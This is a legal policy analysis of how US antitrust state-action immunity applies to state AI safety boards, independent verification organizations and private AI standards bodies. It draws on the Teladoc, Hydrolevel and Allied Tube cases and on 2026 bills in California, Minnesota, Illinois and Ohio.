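
Nine days later, the Eleventh Circuit applied the new rule to Alabama's dental board in *Leeds v. Board of Dental Examiners of Alabama* (2021). SmileDirectClub had sued after the board sent it a cease-and-desist letter. In 2019, the trial judge rejected the board members' immunity defense but paused the case while they appealed. The appeal delayed the case by about two years, even though the Eleventh Circuit had no jurisdiction to hear it. SmileDirectClub also sued in California, where the dispute was over what a challenger has to allege.

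The Eleventh Circuit had been the only federal appeals court to let private parties appeal immediately in this situation, and it treated the Georgia dentists as private parties. The Fifth Circuit has let cities appeal immediately, but in the Louisiana appraisers' case it refused to let a board run by market participants do the same. A state AI board controlled by lab employees would probably have to wait for a final judgment before appealing almost anywhere in the country.

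A trial judge can also certify a controlling question of law for early appeal if there is real disagreement about the answer and a quick ruling could help end the case. The appeals court then decides whether to hear the appeal. The Texas board tried this too late. This route suits a purely legal question, such as whether a governor counts as the state, much better than a factual dispute about whether a governor read the file.

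Tennessee and other states warned the Eleventh Circuit that the cost of litigation would discourage states from regulating. Chief Judge William Pryor doubted this because early appeals had never been common. He may have dismissed the concern too quickly. A board that can't appeal early has to hand over documents and have its members testify, and for an AI board the documents could include messages between members and the labs that employ them. But those messages may also be the best evidence of whether the members were serving the state or their employers.

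The new timing helps challengers but is often not enough, because the board's rule stays in force during the litigation unless a judge suspends it. Teladoc got its injunction in a month, but might not have done so if the board had claimed immunity from the start. A startup that must first win the argument about supervision could run out of money while the rule keeps its product off the market.

### An AI startup's case against the established labs

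Suppose a startup sues the members of the AI board described earlier, on which lab employees hold five of the nine seats. The board requires a $2 million trial before any company releases a model, and the startup cannot afford one. Its case would resemble Teladoc's in several ways.

The Texas and Georgia rules applied to everyone equally, but they did the most damage to companies that kept prices low by skipping the step each rule required. The $2 million trial would have a similarly uneven effect. The lab employees might argue that their companies sell coding assistants and do not compete with the startup's model for biologists. Texas's specialists made much the same argument, and it should fail for the same reason if the board regulates all frontier models.

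The state might also repeat Texas's mistake of relying on ordinary court review and legislative oversight, or Georgia's mistake of relying on a signature.

In the Teladoc case, the Texas board argued that it was too late to challenge a related rule from 2010. Judge Pitman disagreed, partly because one of the doctors suing did not receive a Texas license until 2014 and could not have sued before then. An AI startup founded years after a rule took effect could make the same argument.

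Medical and AI boards differ in how much their members might gain from excluding a competitor. A doctor on the Texas board was one of a very large number in the state and probably gained little personally from keeping Teladoc out. Only a few companies build frontier models, so each might gain a great deal if another were kept out. The case for supervision is therefore stronger for an AI board than for a medical board.

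But the medical and dental companies had an advantage that an AI startup would lack, because their doctors and dentists were licensed by the same boards that were trying to stop them. Pitman relied on this in granting the injunction. Teladoc's doctors already had to meet the same standard of care as other doctors, and the board could discipline them if they did not, so he found it "suspect" that the new rule would improve care any further. AI developers have no comparable license or long-established standard of care. The labs on an AI board could plausibly say that without their rule, nobody would check a dangerous model before its release, which is a much stronger justification than the Texas doctors had.

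The harms also differ. A mistaken telephone diagnosis usually hurts one patient, and there are enough consultations for researchers to count the mistakes, which is how Mehrotra could compare Teladoc with doctors' offices. Researchers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened yet, so it would be unreasonable to reject an AI board's evidence for lacking such statistics. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory tasks may be the best evidence available, although it measures what the model can do, not how often anyone would misuse it.

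The same lack of data would make it easier for established labs to exaggerate a danger. In Texas, a researcher independent of the board wrote its main study and could correct the board's account of his findings. If the labs ran all the trials, the startup might have no such witness.

An AI board could not obtain antitrust immunity by showing that the danger was enormous. The Texas board had asked for a flexible assessment of the risk of self-dealing in its own case, and the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission replied that Justice Kennedy's basic requirements apply regardless. The size of the danger would matter more when a judge decided whether to suspend a board's rule before trial, because that decision must take the public interest into account. Judge Pitman found that stopping Teladoc would raise prices and reduce access to care, and that the board had only anecdotes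 to support its rule. A judge who heard credible evidence that an AI model could help someone kill thousands of people would probably leave the rule in place.

A state should not count on that. The judge would have to evaluate the evidence quickly, perhaps in the month that Pitman had, and might get it wrong. The more serious the danger, the more reason the state has to supervise the board properly, so that the safety rule does not depend on one judge's first impression.

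Medical care is mostly local, so blocking Teladoc affected patients within the state. AI developers usually release the same model everywhere, and a state that blocks one may in practice decide what people in other states can use. Teladoc also claimed that the Texas rules violated the Constitution's Commerce Clause by discriminating against out-of-state doctors, and Judge Pitman allowed that claim to proceed. An AI developer based outside the state would probably add a similar claim. Active supervision would not be a defense to it, because the claim does not arise under antitrust law.

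## State AI bodies tested against the rule

The nine-member AI board in the earlier examples is hypothetical, but California's legislature considered creating a real AI board in 2026. At the start of July, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have created a commission with two seats for AI companies, and an amendment added a seat for an accountant who audits AI. Before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, legislators removed the commission and gave its decisions to a state agency. That change greatly reduced the antitrust risk, though legislators may have made it for other reasons.

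### The commission in the July draft

The full draft appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1. It would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission with seven members:

- a representative of a business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI
- a representative of a similar business with fewer than 100 workers
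- an academic who has researched AI safety
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers' interests
- an accountant
- the attorney general or a designee

The bill originally reserved the accountant's seat for the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the profession, or a designee. The committee's amendments gave the seat to a licensed accountant with experience in AI assurance, who would represent "the accounting and auditing profession." Another amendment let the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one member each, because the advocacy group Encode had warned against giving one branch of government too much influence. That change would have limited the governor's power over the commission but not the industry's. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks every version of the bill, shows that the seat remained reserved for a licensed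 accountant until legislators removed the commission from the bill.

The commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for developers who wanted to do better. It would also have set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending an AI auditor's registration. Those last two powers matter most for antitrust because they affect who can compete in the market for AI audits, and one of the seven members would probably have been selling those audits.

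### Counting the votes

The draft had no quorum or voting rule. Suppose that the commission could act with four members present and decided by a majority of those present. The two company members and the accountant would then have had the following power if all three attended:

| Members present | Votes needed | Could the three decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No, but they could block a decision |
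| 7 | 4 | No |

So the three could have adopted a standard with only their own votes whenever two or three of the other four members were absent. If all four were absent, the commission would have had no quorum.

How often this would happen depends on attendance. If the three always come and each of the other four independently attends 90 percent of the time, the three would be a majority at about 5 percent of scheduled meetings. Over twelve meetings, the chance of this happening at least once is almost even. If the others attend 75 percent of the time, the three would be a majority at 26 percent of meetings. If two of the other seats were vacant, the three would be a majority even at full attendance.

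The accountant's seat made this possible, because the two company members could not have supplied three votes by themselves. The president of the accountancy board might also have been a practicing accountant, but the amendment made it much more likely that the person in that seat would be one.

A legislature could fix this problem in one sentence by requiring four votes for any decision, regardless of how many members attend. The three industry members could then adopt nothing without another member's vote. They could still block a decision when any of the other four was absent, but that would rarely raise an antitrust problem.

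### Whether all three would count

The three votes would matter only if all three members were active market participants. The company members do business in the market for AI products, and the accountant does business in the market for AI audits. A challenger would therefore have to persuade a court either to treat everything within the commission's jurisdiction as one market or to accept that the companies also had a stake in auditing.

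The answer could depend on whom the governor appointed. A business that "deploys" AI could be a frontier lab, a hospital or a supermarket chain. A lab has a strong interest in who examines its models, while a supermarket that buys an occasional audit looks like an ordinary consumer. The small-business seat could have gone to a startup that sells AI testing software, which would compete directly with other auditors. The draft also set no conflict-of-interest rule for commissioners, so the academic might have owned shares in a lab or run an auditing firm. A fourth participant would have given the industry a majority at full attendance.

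An auditor and the companies that pay for audits could vote together even though they would disagree about fees, and probably about how often companies need an audit. Suppose that five members attend and the three vote to require a licensed accountant's signature on every IVO assessment. Accountants would get more work. A large company that already employs an accounting firm would hardly notice the extra cost, but a small group of computer security researchers might have to give up or hire an accountant it did not need. This would be much like dentists deciding who may whiten teeth, although the accountant could reasonably reply that the profession has long experience of keeping auditors independent.

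If the three controlled a decision, the commission would have needed supervision, and the draft did not clearly provide any. The Business and Consumer Services Agency, which would have housed the commission, would have designated individual IVOs but could not have vetoed or changed the commission's criteria. The attorney general would have had a vote, but at a meeting of five, three other members could have formed a majority without it.

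The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, complained that it was unclear whether the commission had to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment before an agency adopts a regulation. The committee's analysis suggested using that process for the final adoption of standards. The process would have produced some of the record that a supervisor needs, but it would not have let commenters overrule the commission.

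The July draft was legally much safer than a board with a lab majority. A court would probably have ruled for the commission in most cases, because nobody could have shown industry control of a well-attended meeting. But a safety rule could still have had a weak legal basis, because the commission's immunity could have depended on who was absent that day.

### What California enacted

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, drops the two tiers of standards and gives the decisions to the Government Operations Agency, a cabinet-level body run by state officials. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs, requirements for applicants, and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The state senate approved the final version 37 to 0.

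Officials with no stake in the market now make the decisions, so the agency resembles the ordinary agencies that Justice Kennedy compared to cities and probably needs to show only clear articulation. SB 813 seems to provide this for the designation of IVOs, because a legislature that orders an agency to write criteria must expect some applicants to fail them.

The industry still has a formal role. The agency must convene working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" and AI safety experts to give input on standards, procedures and criteria. It must then report the groups' findings to the legislature. The law does not limit how many engineers may come from AI companies or set conflict-of-interest rules for the groups. The agency can invite other people but doesn't have to include them in equal numbers.

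### When advice becomes a decision

Formally, the working groups only advise. Under the statute, the agency develops the criteria and the engineers have no vote. Their position is similar to that of the Arizona bar examiners in *Hoover*, who could only make recommendations. *Parker* is also a useful precedent, because growers helped draft California's raisin program but a state commission could change it.

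In practice, the groups could have much more influence. Suppose a working group has eight engineers from four frontier labs and two safety researchers, and it recommends requiring an IVO to have assessed at least three frontier models in the past two years. Requiring experience is sensible, but an outsider usually needs a lab's permission to examine a model thoroughly before its release. The labs would therefore have a large say in which evaluators qualified to assess them, and a new evaluator might never qualify.

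If the agency's officials published that recommendation without considering it, a challenger could argue that the labs, not the agency, had made the decision. The challenger would compare the agency to the insurance offices in *Ticor*, which let insurers' rates take effect without real review. This argument would probably fail in most cases, because the officials have the legal power to decide and no financial interest, and a court would be reluctant to measure how far they deferred to the labs. The agency can easily weaken the argument further.

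The agency could start by asking the group for options and evidence instead of a finished draft. For the three-model rule, its own staff could ask which evaluators would already qualify and whether a newcomer could prove its competence another way. For example, the agency might give each applicant a test model with planted flaws and see how many it finds. Evaluators with no lab contracts should be able to comment. If the agency then chose the three-model rule and explained why the alternative was worse, the decision would be its own, even if the labs' engineers had first proposed the rule.

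The agency also needs to know who employs or funds each adviser, including the safety experts. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported on an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's use, that the investigation used. An official who hears METR and OpenAI agree about something should know about the payment. It doesn't mean that METR's conclusions were biased, and an evaluator may have no other way to afford such work.

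Companies in the working groups could face antitrust liability even if the agency is immune. Competitors may generally recommend a rule to the government together. But if their engineers also agreed to delay their models until the agency finished its criteria, or to stop hiring a particular evaluator, that would be a private agreement of the kind Section 1 covers. The statute that brings competitors together in these groups does not authorize them to make agreements of their own.

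### A voluntary scheme with a compulsory registry

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an AI audit in order to develop or deploy AI in California. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney called the framework "voluntary" and "flexible." An evaluator that fails to become an IVO can still sell its opinion, and a startup that can't afford an IVO can still release its model. The scheme is therefore far less likely to restrain competition than the imaginary board's $2 million trial.

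SB 813 could still affect competition indirectly. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a standard identified through the bill is relevant but not conclusive. Insurers and large customers may also insist on a designated independent verification organization. If they do, an evaluator that loses its designation could lose much of its business, even though the law never required anyone to use it.

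From January 1, 2029, the companion law requires anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California to first register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

This law exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the reporting and independence rules that other registered auditors must follow. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about these accountants. Other auditors might see this as an unfair advantage, but they could not defeat the exemption with a Sherman Act claim, because the legislature itself enacted it. If the accountancy board were lenient with accountants and hard on their competitors, its immunity would depend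 on its membership and supervision.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because they would add California rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, announced the company's support for both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI may well have thought the bills were good policy, and it may also have liked them because it can easily afford an audit, but its motive doesn't affect immunity.

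### Minnesota's independent council

Unlike the July draft, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) would exclude the industry from the body that licenses IVOs. The commissioner of commerce would appoint this body, called the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, and decide how many members it has. The commissioner would also have to delegate powers to the council, including licensing and auditing.

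Council members could not work for a developer or deployer of AI, or hold any interest, "directly or indirectly," in a company whose business consists largely of developing or deploying it. A one-year "postemployment restriction" would apply to AI firms and IVOs, which probably means that a departing member has to wait a year before joining one. A majority of members would be a quorum, and a majority of the quorum could decide, so three votes could be enough on a council of seven, as in the California example. That matters much less here because none of the three could be a lab employee.

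These rules go further than antitrust law requires. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who puts an AI system into operation in the state, which today would include most universities and many charities. Yet it also says the council's civil society member may come from an educational or research institution. Read literally, the employment ban could exclude a professor whose university uses a chatbot to answer students' questions. The ban on indirect interests might also exclude anyone whose retirement fund owns shares in large technology companies.

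The bill is less strict about the market that the council would regulate most directly. Its express bans on employment and shareholding cover AI companies but not IVOs. A member who worked for an IVO would probably break the general rule against incompatible occupations. The bill is less clear about members who own part of an IVO, unless the IVO's business also consists largely of developing or deploying AI. A few members with shares in auditing firms could therefore decide which competing auditors get a license, and the council might then need supervision after all. The drafters could solve this by extending the express bans to IVOs.

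### Rules that take effect on notice

Minnesota's bill has a more serious problem after an IVO gets its license. To get one, an applicant must file a plan that defines acceptable levels of risk, describes its tests, and sets out what developers must do to pass. The state reviews the substance of the plan and can reject it. It can license the applicant only if it finds every element adequate, or it can limit the license to the risks that the plan handles well.

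Changing the plan would be much easier. The IVO would send the commissioner a written notice explaining any material change, which would take effect at once. The commissioner would then have six months to ask for more information or reject all or part of the change. After a rejection, the IVO would have 30 days to revise its plan and consider whether it must reassess any models.

In *Ticor*, the title insurers' rates took effect only after a deadline had passed. In Minnesota, an IVO's new rule could apply without that wait, for six months before the commissioner rejected it and for another month while the IVO revised its plan. If the commissioner never read the notice, the rule would stay in place.

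Suppose an IVO that verifies models against cyberattacks starts requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, which open-weight developers cannot do. They could still operate, because the bill doesn't require verification. But if a verified model injured someone through a risk that the IVO was licensed to check, its developer would have a rebuttable presumption against liability, which the injured person would have to overcome with evidence. Open-weight developers would lose that protection for future injuries when the IVO revoked their verification, even though no state official had decided that the requirement was a good idea.

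The IVO could not defend such a change by citing the state's approval of its original plan, and the council's independence would not help if no council member had reviewed the change. The IVO might not need a defense, depending on how antitrust law treats private standards bodies.

If somebody leaks the questions in a safety test, an IVO should not keep using the test for six months while an official considers the replacement. But most changes are less urgent than that. The bill could let emergency changes take effect for, say, 30 days and require the state's written approval for them to last longer. Ordinary changes could wait for approval from the start.

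The March 24, 2026 text of Minnesota's SF 4636 is a proposal, in the form its sponsors introduced. In September, McNerney's office described California's SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the nation, which suggests that Minnesota had not enacted SF 4636 by then.

### Virginia, Illinois and Ohio

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. If the commission recommends one, it must also consider a licensing scheme and whether a state agency could run it. Its report was due by November 1, 2026. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the measure among the year's enacted AI laws, but a study doesn't exclude anyone from a market. The study gives Virginia a chance to decide who will sit on a licensing body before creating one.

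Illinois went further than California on audits without creating an AI board. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law applies to developers of large AI models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law every year. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the audit reports, and developers must publish summaries.

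The Illinois legislature imposed the audit requirement, so no board needs immunity for it. But auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. In California, the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the whole system of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent." If private auditors and labs write those standards together, the legislature's immunity will not automatically cover their agreement. The Illinois law may make California's voluntary designation more valuable, since a lab that needs an annual audit might prefer an auditor that California has approved.

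Ohio's HB 628 would let the state license IVOs and give developers that complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court. Lauren Wilson of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 in California, told an Ohio House committee on March 11, 2026 that participation would be voluntary. She compared verification to a "green check" and expected schools and healthcare purchasers to be early users, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing. If she is right, a voluntary license could become a practical necessity in those markets. The committee did not vote that day, and Ohio's bill, like Minnesota's, should be treated as a proposal.

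### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Congress had not overridden any of these state laws by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a year of attempts to override them without a statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FTC later proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to displace state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's act in court, but the state replaced it before any court ruled on their lawsuits.

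A statute could change this. The draft Great American AI Act, an early federal proposal, would have had a federal center license IVOs and required large frontier developers to use a licensed IVO. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws.

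The same two sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported. Of the state measures, Illinois's annual audit is the most likely to be barred, though that depends partly on what "new" means. SB 813 and AB 1405 are probably safe, because SB 813 places no duty on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. In November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would let stronger state laws stand.

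Existing federal antitrust law gives the FTC another way to attack some state AI rules. If labs controlled a state AI board and nobody supervised it, the FTC could challenge the board's decisions as it challenged the North Carolina dentists' letters. An administration that dislikes state AI regulation might find such a board an attractive target. It would find this route much harder to use against California's agency or the Illinois legislature.

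### Four ways to seat the industry

A state that wants advice from AI companies can put their employees in several positions. The choice affects both the legal risk and how much technical knowledge the state loses:

| Design | Legal risk | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|
| Officials only | Low, if the statute clearly articulates the policy | Most |
| Officials decide, industry advises | Low, if the officials actually decide | Little |
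| Industry has a minority of seats and members recuse themselves | Moderate, depending on attendance and the recusal rule | Some, and more with each recusal |
| Industry controls the board and an official supervises it | High | Least on the board, but the supervisor needs expertise too |

A board made up only of officials is the easiest to defend. Its members may not understand the models they regulate, though a state can reduce this problem by paying enough to hire former lab employees who have sold their shares. Minnesota's council, a variation on this design, relies on independent outsiders. A state can define independence so strictly that few qualified people are eligible, as Minnesota's rules do.

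Minority seats with recusal are hard to make work. A lab employee who steps aside only when a decision names her company can still vote on general rules, which may do the most to exclude competitors. Requiring her to step aside whenever a decision affects the AI market would leave her little to vote on. On California's proposed commission, the recusal of three members would have left only four to decide. If recused members did not count toward the quorum, one absence among the other four would have prevented a quorum. A state that chooses this design should let industry members speak, exclude them from votes on standards and licensing, and set a quorum that the other members can reach without them.

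When industry members control a board under a state supervisor, the experts stay in charge, and they may be willing to share more information with a board they run. But the state needs a supervisor who can understand their reasons for every important decision and overrule them if necessary. A state that can find and pay such a person could instead let her make the decisions, with the same experts advising her. The state would get nearly the same advice and have much less to prove in court.

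California's final design is the best of the four for most states, but the agency may lack staff who know enough to disagree with the labs' engineers. California has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, and it should use some of that time to hire such staff.

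## Private standards bodies and industry-funded regulators

A private group's AI safety standard can affect competition once insurers and customers start asking for it, even if no state official takes part. The group's members may compete with the companies that the standard excludes, and state-action immunity doesn't cover the group unless a state has given it a role. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem twice in the 1980s, in cases about boilers and electrical wiring.

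### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers is a nonprofit that publishes hundreds of technical codes. The codes are advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that included a time delay.

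John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay complied. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply, and a staff member signed it without checking it. The reply suggested that a time delay was unsafe, although a device with a short delay could still cut off the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

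Hydrolevel complained, and the society wrote back that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers remained wary. The society later investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped write the letter. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, held it liable anyway because the chairman had "apparent authority," meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his answer as the society's. Blackmun reasoned that a standards body liable only for conduct it had approved would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers.

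Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the society received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to triple damages. The society could have avoided the expense of checking every answer twice by requiring a second review only when an answer condemned a product. The majority also left room for honest mistakes, noting that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

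### A packed meeting

The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) was a member of the National Fire Protection Association, the standards body that publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code with little or no change. The code approved steel tubing for electrical wires. In 1980 a maker of plastic tubing proposed adding its product, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

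Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel tubing, planned with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 new members and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

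The plastic company sued. A jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a high-rise building. The jury still found that Allied Tube had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, before tripling. By 1987 the code allowed plastic tubing in all buildings.

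Allied Tube argued that it had been petitioning the government. Antitrust law generally lets competitors ask the government together for a law that hurts their rivals. This protection comes from *Noerr*, a 1961 case about railroads that ran a publicity campaign for laws against truckers. The railroads were immune even though they wanted to weaken a competitor and used deceptive methods. Allied Tube said that winning the association's vote was the most effective way to lobby governments, since they routinely adopted the electrical code.

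Justice William Brennan, writing for seven justices, thought this argument had "some force," because Allied Tube really wanted to influence the law. But by the same reasoning, competitors could fix a price as long as they also proposed it to the government as the official price. The association had no official authority, and many of the people voting had money at stake. Brennan said companies could still lobby governments directly, run publicity campaigns, or argue from accurate evidence before an impartial standards body, but could not fill the deciding body with people who share their financial interest.

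Brennan admitted that the case was "close to the line." Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, objected that people who help write safety codes for governments would now face antitrust suits. Brennan replied that the holding covered only people with an economic interest who exercise decision-making power, not those trying to persuade an independent body. The distinction is workable, but it does little to reassure people in an industry where most of the experts have an economic interest.

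### How a private standard becomes law

Suppose engineers from four frontier labs form a standards group. They vote for a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release, which open-weight developers can't do. How antitrust law applies depends on what the state does with the rule.

If the state does nothing and the standard is purely voluntary, the group and the labs have no state-action immunity and would have to defend the standard on its merits. Their joint vote can be an agreement even if each lab then decides for itself whether to follow the standard, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube* that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. A voluntary standard can still harm a competitor. The electrical code in that case hurt a plastic conduit maker partly because insurers and inspectors chose to rely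 on it.

If a state studies the rule and then adopts it, the state body that adopts it needs immunity. How much that body has to prove depends, as with any other rule, on whether it is a legislature, an agency run by officials or a board controlled by lab employees. The labs may urge adoption, and *Noerr* protects them from liability for harm that the resulting law causes. That protection is weaker outside politics, because deceiving an agency or a court can be an abuse of its procedures. A lab that gives an agency false test results therefore takes a greater risk than one that exaggerates in a newspaper advertisement.

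A government's adoption of a private standard also doesn't excuse harm that the standard causes independently of that adoption. The $3.8 million in damages in *Allied Tube* covered only this kind of harm. If California adopted the labs' rule, an open-weight developer might still sue over customers it lost in Nevada, or in California before the law took effect.

The third possibility is a statute that requires developers to follow the group's standard "as revised from time to time." Whenever the group revises its standard, the law changes without any decision by a state official. The labs would be in much the same position as the wine producers in *Midcal*, who chose the prices that California enforced. The group and its members would need both clear articulation and active supervision for antitrust immunity.

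*Noerr* would not help the group's members much here, because they would be making the decision themselves, not asking the government to make it. The state would also have trouble arguing that its legislature had deliberately chosen to trust the group, because *Parker* held that a state can't create immunity just by authorizing private parties to violate the Sherman Act. The state can avoid most of this trouble by adopting a dated edition of the standard and having an official review each update before it becomes binding.

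### IVOs that decide how much risk is acceptable

Unlike a standards group, an IVO can be a single company. If an IVO independent of the labs tightens its own definition of acceptable risk, there is probably no agreement among competitors to challenge under Section 1. The IVO may therefore not need immunity, even where the change takes effect before any official reviews it, as under Minnesota's bill.

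The risk is much greater if labs own the IVO, sit on its board, or lend it the engineers who write its rules, because its definition of acceptable risk may then be the labs' joint decision. Several independent IVOs could create a similar problem by agreeing on a common threshold, since they compete for developers' business.

Under *Hydrolevel*, even an honestly run IVO could be liable for a scheme it didn't know about. Suppose it borrows an engineer from a frontier lab to answer developers' questions. A startup's customer asks whether an open-weight model can meet a requirement for "adequate control after release," and the engineer replies on the IVO's letterhead that it can't. The IVO could be liable if the engineer had arranged this with the lab and the lab's sales staff used the letter against the startup. It should keep borrowed engineers away from questions that affect their employers'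 rivals, have someone else check any negative answer about a product, and publish its interpretations so that developers can challenge them.

California's agency will write the criteria for choosing IVOs, but that won't make each IVO's later judgment about a model the state's judgment.

Defining acceptable risk is also harder to defend as a purely technical task than testing a boiler part. An expert can estimate how much a model helps a beginner make a pathogen, but it is partly a question of values how much of that risk the public should bear in return for cheaper medical research. A legislature or agency could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the measurement to IVOs, so that the labs have less influence over the most contestable part of the decision.

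The Frontier Model Forum already coordinates risk management among its members, which in April 2026 included every major frontier lab except xAI, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). If a body like this set release standards by a vote of its members, nobody would need to pack the meeting with allies, because every voter would already have a stake in the result. The labs could take much less antitrust risk by publishing research on how to run a good test and letting each company decide what to do about the results.

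### The 2004 standards statute

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. An organization qualifies under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2022) only if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. In its findings, Congress described balance as preventing "any single group of interested persons" from dominating the work. A group in which only frontier labs vote would probably not qualify, but one that also gave real power to startups, open-weight developers, independent researchers and customers might.

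Under the U.S. Code, courts must judge a qualifying organization's standards work under the rule of reason rather than treat it as automatically illegal. If the organization has notified the government of that work, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. The FTC notes that the act also has special rules for attorneys' fees. The protected work includes interpreting a standard, so an organization in the boiler society's position could now limit its damages by filing a notification in advance.

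The act doesn't give the organization immunity, and it protects participating companies even less. The definition of a standards organization excludes its participants, and another provision leaves their liability unchanged if they work in a business likely to benefit directly from the standard. Allied Tube would therefore still owe triple damages, as would a frontier lab that rigged a vote on a safety standard. The act also doesn't cover price fixing, dividing up markets, or exchanging cost and price information that the standard doesn't require.

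It makes sense to lower antitrust damages for standards organizations but not for their members. Congress found that the organizations don't stand to benefit from their members' antitrust violations. The members may benefit a great deal, and lowering their damages would make violations cheaper for them.

### A FINRA for AI

Several people proposed in 2026 that the federal government require AI labs to join a private regulator. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms must belong to it, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules.

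Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, argued in April for a private regulator for AI. He argued that a lab that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later and loses customers and investors to labs that don't. Each lab might accept a stricter rule if its competitors had to follow it too. A private regulator could also pay engineers far more than the government does, and update its tests faster than Congress can pass laws. Thomas thought speed mattered because a court can't undo a catastrophe.

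According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google published its own version in June, called a "FARO." Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models as well. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal plan on July 14. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the leading labs would fund a body whose board included independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous capabilities. At first, labs would submit their models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the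 idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful.

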